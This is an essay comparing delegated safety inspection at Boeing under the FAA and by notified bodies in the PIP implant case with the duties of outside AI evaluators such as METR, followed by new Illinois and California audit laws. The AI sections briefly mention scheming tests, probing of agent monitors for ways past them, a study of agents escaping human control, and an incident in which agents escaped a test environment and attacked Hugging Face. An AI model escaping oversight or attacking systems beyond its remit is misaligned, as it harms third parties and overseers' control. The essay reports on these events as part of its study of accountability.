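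The fullest inquiry is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after 18 months of work. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, activated by mistake, and he called the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

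The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegated staff. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The first figure does not show that anyone approved something unsafe, since people may have counted an impatient email as pressure. The second is more troubling because the FAA depended on these same people to report the pressure. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators had also seen signs of undue pressure on the unit.

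Some of the pressure came through reporting lines. In 2020 the FAA alleged that employees in two Boeing units had reported to managers outside the approved ODA structure between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that managers outside the unit had pressed or interfered with members between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that includes both crashes. The agency proposed fines of about $1.25 million, although it found that the members had still done their inspections properly.

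Delegation was only one of the causes. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA also certified the MAX as a change to an aircraft it had first approved in 1967, so reviewers concentrated on the parts that were new. The committee accused the FAA of "regulatory capture", partly because FAA managers had sometimes overruled agency engineers in Boeing's favour, so a government inspector working under those managers might not have blocked the plane's approval either.

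The four employees who knew about the simulator test had a duty to the FAA, but its extent was less certain. A delegate asked to approve a wiring diagram must judge it honestly, but may not have to pass on everything that colleagues mention about the rest of the plane. If the duty stops at the assigned item, the FAA loses much of the benefit of having a representative inside the company, but if it covers everything, colleagues will stop talking openly around the delegate.

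### The 2020 law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed several rules for company units.

The FAA now approves unit members directly, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*, though the company still proposes them. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA may let a company fill a post provisionally for up to 30 days while the FAA considers an application, but only if it is satisfied with the company's systems for keeping unit members' decisions reliable.

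The act also requires the FAA to appoint safety advisers, who stay in contact with unit members throughout a certification project. Members with doubts can therefore talk to someone who does not work for Boeing.

Interference with unit members is now unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that interference includes undue pressure and assigning work unrelated to certification, which a manager could use to sideline an inspector without openly pressuring them. Supervisors at companies that make large airliners can be personally fined. Members must report interference to colleagues in a designated office of their own company, which investigates and passes credible reports to the FAA.

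The act could not change who pays the members. It ordered an expert review of these units, and the panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking the company uses to decide whom to lay off first.

The pressure also continued. The FAA (2025) found that between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the plane did not comply. The agency included this in proposed fines totaling $3.1 million, a small sum for a company whose gross profit was nearly $20 billion in 2018.

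The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. According to View from the Wing, officials tried to restore part of this power in 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections. In September 2025 the FAA began a more careful trial in which Boeing and government inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months it found that both groups were reporting comparable production quality, and it returned the power in full in July 2026.

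The trial is better evidence about delegates than most regulators collect, because Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's own staff examined planes from the same production lines in the same months. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its staff, and they may be less strict once the comparison ends. The trial also covered only finished planes. The MAX's fault was in the approved design, so a plane built to that design would have passed either inspection.

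### Notified bodies

European law delegates the certification of risky medical devices to outside organizations called "notified bodies", usually private testing firms. A national authority designates and supervises each body, and the government notifies the European Commission of it, hence the name. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, which may be in another country. It needs the body's certificate to put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU. The EU has since given notified bodies a role in checking certain high-risk AI systems.

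A national authority does not normally repeat the notified body's work before a device goes on sale, so the certificate serves the purpose that government approval would serve elsewhere. Like an auditor with a reporting duty, a notified body must tell its national authority when it withdraws or restricts a certificate.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants and hired the German testing firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. For years PIP filled most of the implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel named in its approved file. French inspectors discovered this in 2010. About 30,000 French women had the implants, and more than 18,000 later had them removed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Tens of thousands of women abroad also had them.

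TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without recording a breach of the rules. They examined the design file and audited the company's quality system, meaning its documents and procedures for making each implant to the approved design. They did not test the implants. PIP knew when the annual inspections were coming and hid the home-made gel.

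PIP went bankrupt, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence. Many patients could not claim from PIP's insurer because the policy covered only harm in France. In *Das allgemeine Verbot der Diskriminierung aus Gründen der Staatsangehörigkeit kann nicht geltend* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a patient could not use the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination to challenge that limit. This left TÜV Rheinland as the solvent company that patients could sue.

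### Schmitt

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that surprise visits or a look at PIP's purchase records would have exposed the fraud. After she lost in two courts, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) asked the EU's highest court what the medical devices directive required. The EU court answered in February 2017 in *Schmitt* (C-219/15).

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced visits or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But it also held that a body faced with evidence that a device may not comply must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations under the directive. A body that learns of a suspicious delivery therefore cannot wait until next year's visit to act.

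The court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but held that this did not mean the directive itself gave patients a right to damages. National law decides when a careless notified body has to pay, provided that national rules do not make EU law practically impossible to enforce.

The first two holdings are in tension, because a body must act on warning signs but has no general duty to look at the records where it would be most likely to find them. A body that examines little could therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that examines a lot. The EU's newer regulation on medical devices, which has applied since 2021, partly closes this gap. It requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test samples of the products. It also bars manufacturers from applying to two bodies at once for the same device and requires them to disclose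 earlier applications that another body refused.

### How the German and French courts ruled

Schmitt lost her case in June 2017. In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the Bundesgerichtshof followed the EU court's answer and found that she had not shown that anything should have alerted TÜV Rheinland. German law sometimes lets outsiders sue on a contract that was meant to protect them too, but in another patient's case the Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that patients could not sue this way on the agreement between PIP and its notified body. The court left room for a claim that the body had broken a law meant to protect patients, but a claimant would still have to prove the breach.

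The French cases took longer and had the opposite outcome. As the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts, in 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland and the subsidiary liable to several distributors and hundreds of patients. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared them in 2015, finding that they had done what the rules required of a certifier. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that judgment in 2018.

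In a separate case with more than 20,000 claimants, the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV Rheinland liable in February 2021. The court compared the gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier with the amount it would have needed for the implants it made. The purchases were obviously too small, year after year. The court thought this should have led to surprise inspections, which would have exposed the hidden gel. According to DW's *PIP breast implants*, the court ordered the firm to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, at least €39 million in total, and rejected about 6,200 other claims for lack of evidence.

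After a later defeat in Paris, TÜV Rheinland insisted that a notified body's task is not to uncover fraud and that nothing had ever suggested the implants might not comply. It also noted that an appeal court in Versailles had sided with it in January 2021. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the French criminal courts had even recognised the firm as a victim of PIP's fraud. But a victim of fraud can also be careless, like a bank clerk who accepts a forged cheque without checking the signature.

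The Cour de cassation confirmed the firm's liability in May 2023, finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of "control, prudence and vigilance" (translated from the French quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin). This did not contradict *Schmitt*, because the warning signs were in documents the auditors had already read. They had checked the purchase orders, which showed too little gel. They had also found large and repeated departures from the approved quality system and played down their importance.

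The Cour de cassation (2023) also limited how far back the firm could be held responsible. The appeal judges had held it responsible for certified implants from April 2001 onwards, but they also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy at an audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and set aside part of the judgment. A woman who received an implant in 2003 therefore has a much weaker case against the firm than a woman who received one in 2006, though PIP may have used the same gel in both implants.

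Courts have also had to decide how much each woman should get. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports awards of between €7,000 and €37,000 to 13 women. In January 2026, almost 16 years after the scandal broke, the Toulon court made final awards of between €6,000 and €47,000 to 371 women, 341 of them British, according to EFE. Their lawyer expected more such decisions over the following two years.

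### How a delegate differs from an auditor with a reporting duty

| | Member of a company's FAA unit | Notified body | Auditor with a reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose powers | The FAA's | A power to certify that comes from the state | Its own, under contract and company law |
| Who can dismiss | The FAA can end the authority; the company can end the job | The state can end the designation; the manufacturer can move to another body | The company, usually through its board or shareholders |
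| Who is liable to the public | Mainly the company, as manufacturer | The body, if national law allows it | The auditor, to a limited group of investors |

If an auditor keeps quiet, the regulator could still find out and act. But when a delegate wrongly signs off on a product, the state has in effect approved it. Customers and foreign governments then rely on that approval, and the regulator may be reluctant to admit its mistake.

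Both the FAA and Boeing can remove a delegate, but Boeing's threat is more serious because an engineer who loses the job also loses the FAA's authority, while one who loses only the authority may still have a job. The 2020 law could only make Boeing's threat harder to carry out. A notified body is less exposed because it has other clients, but it knows that a manufacturer can take its next product to a competitor.

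Delegation can also leave the public with nobody to sue for a bad inspection. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue the government over the FAA's certification of an airliner that later caught fire in flight. The FAA had chosen to spot-check the manufacturer's work, and the Court treated that as a policy choice judges should not second-guess. The families of the MAX victims still had a remedy because Boeing could pay. PIP was bankrupt and its insurer covered only one country, so the inspector's liability mattered far more to PIP's patients.

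Liability gives a notified body a strong financial reason to inspect more carefully, since one manufacturer's fees are unlikely to cover the claims of 13,000 patients. It may also lead bodies to raise their prices or refuse small manufacturers with unusual products. TÜV Rheinland's objection is fair to the extent that a certifier should not have to guarantee its client's honesty, but the French rule only makes the body liable for missing evidence that was available to it.

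### Does the expertise leave the state any choice?

Defenders of delegation usually argue that only industry has enough people who understand the product. View from the Wing puts the number of FAA certification engineers at about 400, with fewer than 100 assigned to Boeing, which has 40,000 or more engineers. The FAA would need a workforce like Boeing's to repeat the company's work. If it tried with its present staff, certification would become extremely slow, and its engineers would spend their time on routine parts instead of new and dangerous ones.

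This argument is persuasive about routine work, but the ratio exaggerates the problem. Checking a design takes far fewer people than producing one, and most of Boeing's engineers never work on certification. A few people at the FAA could have caught the fault in MCAS if someone had told them that the function relied on one sensor and that a test pilot had struggled to control it.

A state that delegates its checking because it lacks experts has less reason to hire them, and after twenty years it may be unable to judge the inspectors it relies on. Delegation can therefore be unavoidable at a given time because of earlier decisions to delegate.

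Moving the expert outside the company, as Europe does, solves only part of the problem. Boeing's unit members were close enough to learn about the simulator test, but their careers depended on Boeing. TÜV Rheinland's auditors did not depend on PIP for their careers, but they were outsiders in the factory, so PIP could hide the gel from them. The state mostly has to protect insiders from their employer, and it has to give outsiders the right to arrive unannounced and examine the company's books.

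Government still needs some expertise whichever kind of delegate it uses, if only to decide which questions are too important to delegate. Congress made one such decision in the 2020 law, which bars the FAA from delegating a finding of compliance for critical features of large airliners until FAA staff have checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

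## What do paid AI evaluators owe the companies that hire them?

The outside evaluators who worked on frontier AI models in 2025 and 2026 mostly had no authority from the state, unlike notified bodies or Boeing engineers who sign for the FAA. They could work only because a developer gave them access, which the developer could end. Their duties to developers therefore come mainly from the terms of that access, many of which are private.

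### Who the evaluators are and what they receive

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It became known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete without human help. METR's *Updates* shows that by late 2026 it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. It had also spent three weeks on each company's system for monitoring AI agents, looking for ways past it.

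Other evaluators specialise. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue their own goals and hide them from people. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews what Anthropic writes about chemical and biological weapons. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, has agreed to work inside Anthropic.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes "fact generation", such as running a test on a model, from "evidence analysis", judging what a company's own facts show. Apollo generates facts, and it can usually publish the test result that supports its conclusion. METR analyses evidence when it reviews a risk report, and much of that evidence is proprietary. An evaluator who studies the company as well as its product will therefore owe the company more secrecy.

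METR is funded by donations, whereas clients usually pay the professionals who work for them. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. Developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge customers for. Faculty is a commercial business and presumably charges a fee, but its contract with Anthropic is not public.

Access can matter as much as money. METR can replace one donor with another, but only Anthropic can provide Anthropic's internal data. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Evaluators don't all depend on access equally. Shlegeris thinks Redwood would be sorry to lose its official relationships with developers but would survive, because it doesn't depend on them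 much.

Taxpayers fund government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which answer to ministers or officials. The American centre didn't need permission to evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek because anyone can download them, but it would need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. METR is a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office, so it holds some developers' secrets while advising officials who might want that information.

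### What evaluators agree to

One contract between a developer and an evaluator, seen by Reuters, can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information in a report without the developer's consent. Such clauses are ordinary in the technology business, but they have an unusual effect here because a fact about how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

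In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

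Ten days later, Anthropic announced three levels of access, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can dispute the redactions in public |
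| Third, currently METR | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Similar to the second level |

At the third level, six METR employees have company hardware and office space. They still can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The last exclusion could matter a great deal, because METR would probably never see any doubts Anthropic's lawyers had about whether the company was complying with the law.

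Some evaluators also promise not to reveal who took part. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could escape human control. Any company could leave at any point, and METR would then treat it as if it had never joined. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participants received the draft as a courtesy and could not veto it. But if a fifth company had joined and left after seeing its results, readers would still have seen a report on four companies and could not have known that one was missing. METR may have needed this term to get anyone to take part in a first attempt, but it meant that a company could keep bad results secret by leaving.

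Developers also decide how long evaluators can investigate and what they see first. In 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate. The evaluators planned for two days but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Reuters, they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, though they stood by the findings. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting.

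That admission is more revealing than the contract terms. No clause required METR and Redwood to worry about whether the next developer would give them access. They wanted future investigations to happen, which is a respectable motive, but it led them to give OpenAI some of the consideration that a loyal adviser gives a client.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest example of these terms in practice. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if the effect is large.

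METR worked on its estimate of Anthropic's progress from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic also shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power it used for training and its own forecasts. This work was separate from the office access that Anthropic announced in October.

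METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

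The estimate was sensitive to choices METR had to make. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Some of the support came from informal polls and interviews, in which staff using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found such answers hard to interpret, and a twelvefold gain in people's own work is indeed difficult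 to square with a doubling in the pace of progress.

### What METR could and could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and METR was entitled to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

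Earlier redactions mattered much less. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out some long extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances and some context about an interim report. Sato, a METR employee, said publicly that none of this affected the conclusions. In the four-company pilot, METR noted no important redactions beyond those it marked in the text.

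At Anthropic, METR tried to make up for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one gap covers the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR reported seeing no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it also said that its view had changed several times as it learned more. A second opinion on that finding would be especially useful, but outsiders can't give one without the redacted analysis.

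METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, that its own team disagreed, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it should on such a serious question.

Like METR, a company's auditor publishes a conclusion and keeps the evidence private. But accounting rules define what the auditor's opinion means, and an official can demand the workpapers later, as the IRS did from Arthur Young. METR's readers have no agreed definition of "twice as fast", so they have to judge the evaluator instead of the evidence.

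### The August risk report

METR could tell the public more about Anthropic's own earlier statements. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

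The public sentence was literally true but misleading, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure. A lawyer who described a client's affairs to an outsider this way might well breach the rule against partly true but misleading statements.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

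Anthropic evidently let METR quote the private report against the public one, which a client with a veto might have refused. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it wrote that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. The record therefore supports Anthropic's statement that METR controls its own conclusions, and the remaining dispute between them is about evidence.

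### The case for secrecy

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes how its members use outside evaluators in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It accepts that evaluators need independent judgement. But it says they may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly if the methods would reveal dangerous information or company secrets, or if the tests need computer systems that the developer can't safely share. The forum also thinks few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, so it has developers choose when to bring in evaluators and how deeply they should look. It presents this as current practice because no prescribed standards existed.

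These limits are sensible when a company wants a second opinion for its own use, but less satisfactory when outsiders rely on the findings, because a developer with a worrying model could deliberately choose a narrow review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company withholds some information because it would help malicious people and some because it is commercially sensitive. After METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added a third reason in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and so would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had still made the right decision.

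Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had made the opposite case in September. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. She expected three benefits:

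1. Competitors would learn one another's safety practices, since they rarely share details privately.
2. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from speed, could take part in setting standards.
3. Anyone could tell a good evaluator from a bad or overfriendly one.

Cotra's first benefit and McCandlish's fear both depend on rivals learning from what evaluators publish, but they involve different kinds of facts. A description of how Anthropic monitors its agents would mostly help a rival control its own models, while a description of which research methods AI has sped up would mostly help it build stronger ones. McCandlish's argument is strong for the second kind, which includes much of what METR studied at Anthropic, but it would be a poor reason to hide weak safeguards.

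The main difficulty with redacting a report for safety reasons is that the company may also have a commercial interest in redacting it. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market, and McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one reason for the redactions. Outsiders can't tell which redactions protect the world and which protect the company's lead, but an evaluator who has seen the original can help. Earlier in 2026, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and METR assessed the redactions in the public version against four criteria. Readers still have to trust METR, but on a narrower question.

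The security case is easier to accept, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and spent a large amount of its credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems it had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

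Under its own rules, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects clients but somewhat weakens METR's quality control, since colleagues who don't know about a project can't question it.

According to Reuters, developers have considered going further by having their employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. Observers might prevent theft, but staff would speak less freely in front of them, and METR had asked for private interviews. A ban on simultaneous work would make it harder to compare companies and leave the evaluator more dependent on its current host. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey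 Hinton, signed an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Contract or profession?

An evaluator's duties on confidentiality, redaction, scope and security come from its agreements with the developer. If it breaks them, the developer can end its access and may be able to sue. Negligence law may also require the evaluator to work carefully, for example by making sure that a hacking test doesn't reach a real company's computers. METR has scanned its past evaluations for such incidents and has found no sign of any so far.

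METR's agreement with Anthropic gave it the right to disclose redactions, but nothing METR has published suggests that the agreement required it to. METR disclosed them because its own transparency policy calls for it. Another evaluator could accept the same terms and stay silent about redactions without breaking any promise.

An evaluator at Anthropic's second or third level doesn't owe the company a full duty of loyalty, because Anthropic has given up control over the evaluator's conclusions. A first-level evaluator is closer to a private adviser, because Anthropic can block publication of the evaluator's report. Calling both "independent evaluators" hides this difference, so readers should ask who controlled publication before they rely on a result.

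Professional duties are harder to find. Evaluating an AI model doesn't require a licence, and no organisation appears to have the power to discipline someone for doing it carelessly or dishonestly. A chartered accountant who joins an evaluation team still answers to ICAEW or ACCA, and a lawyer to the bar, but most evaluators are researchers and engineers. METR has set its own commitments, which it can change. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove, and its president, Chris Painter, says it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being".

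An evaluator who reveals a developer's secret may face a lawsuit, while one who softens a finding to stay on good terms with the developer risks, at most, criticism from other researchers. Evaluators have no disciplinary body yet, so they are held accountable partly through published evidence that other researchers can check. Heavy redaction makes that checking harder, which protects evaluators who do poor work as well as the client.

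## What do paid AI evaluators owe public bodies?

A legislature can impose duties on evaluators that no developer would put in a contract. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws about outside auditors of AI, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would go much further. No evaluator has worked under these rules yet, because Illinois will not require audits until 2028 and California will not require auditors to register until 2029.

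Under both states' laws, the evaluator gives its findings to the client and does not have to report them to a public body. The bill in Congress would make evaluators of the largest developers report to the government and the developer at the same time.

Suppose a developer promises in its published safety policy to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. To keep up with a competitor, it releases a model without running the tests, and an outside auditor discovers this in the company's internal records. Whether any official hears about it depends on which of these rules applies.

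### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), this made Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of AI models. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The audit rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Like California and New York, Illinois requires these companies to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage, for example by helping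 someone make a biological weapon.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first crosses the thresholds if that is later, it must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure:

1. The developer chooses an auditor with experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
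2. The developer gives the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. It may forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and impose confidentiality.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. It also describes its own methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report.
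4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends a redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes what the state receives only as "the audit report." DLA Piper, Latham & Watkins, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), specify a redacted copy.

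The developer decides what to redact, and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to see the full report. The developer has to keep an unredacted copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General could probably obtain it in a lawsuit.

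State officials will therefore read much the same version as everyone else. An Illinois official who received a report redacted as heavily as METR's report on Anthropic would learn no more from it than a journalist would. A developer has good reason to hide a security weakness from the public, but less reason to hide it from the agency that would have to respond to an attack. According to LegiScan, Illinois also exempted specified information about the Act from its freedom of information law, so the state could presumably have kept a full report confidential.

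Illinois could have asked to inspect reports at the developer's offices, as the auditor may have to do, without holding any copies. That would have addressed the best argument for its rule, which is that hackers would want to steal a file describing the weaknesses of every major AI developer.

Lawyers also disagree about what the auditor has to check. DLA Piper thinks the audit covers the Act's section on safety frameworks, while Levi and colleagues think it covers all the developer's obligations under the Act. Under the second interpretation, the auditor would also check whether the developer had reported critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. That would be valuable because officials can't easily discover an incident that a developer has hidden.

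### What the Illinois auditor owes the state

The Act regulates the auditor's work mostly through the developer. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and its report must contain what the Act requires. But the penalties that Levi and colleagues list apply only to the developer, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur them by failing to arrange the audit or by failing to publish or send a compliant report. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and private parties can't sue under it.

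The auditor has a duty not to deceive the state but no duty to contact it, even if the developer redacts too much of the report or never sends it. The lead auditor certifies the results with a signature, knowing that the developer will send them to officials, so someone who signed a false report would be deceiving the state as well as the public. General laws against fraud might then apply.

In the example, the auditor must describe the missing tests as a material deviation from the framework. The developer may redact some details, such as which attacks it failed to test for, but it would have difficulty justifying hiding the deviation itself. Delay is the larger problem, because if the developer skipped the tests in January and received the audit report in December, the state might not learn that they were skipped until the following January. The 72-hour rule wouldn't help, because it covers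 events such as a loss of control that causes injury, not skipped tests.

Law firms already advise developers to treat the audit as a possible source of evidence against them. Cooley warns that reports "may inadvertently become roadmaps for regulators" and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege. Amerada Hess had the same worry about its auditor's tax workpapers. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one, so that developers can find and fix problems early. A trial audit would probably make models safer, but the state would never see the report, and the developer would learn how strict an auditor is before choosing one for the official audit.

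Developers may have few auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins notes that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence that the Act requires. The choice also affects the state, because only an accounting firm would normally answer to a professional body for a careless report.

### California's register of auditors

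California regulated auditors without requiring audits. Two state laws, AB 1405 on the registration of AI auditors and SB 813 on independent verification organisations (IVOs), took final form on 9 September 2026. IVOs are private bodies that a government approves to assess AI.

According to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Earlier versions of the bill set a start date of January 2027, which some summaries still give.

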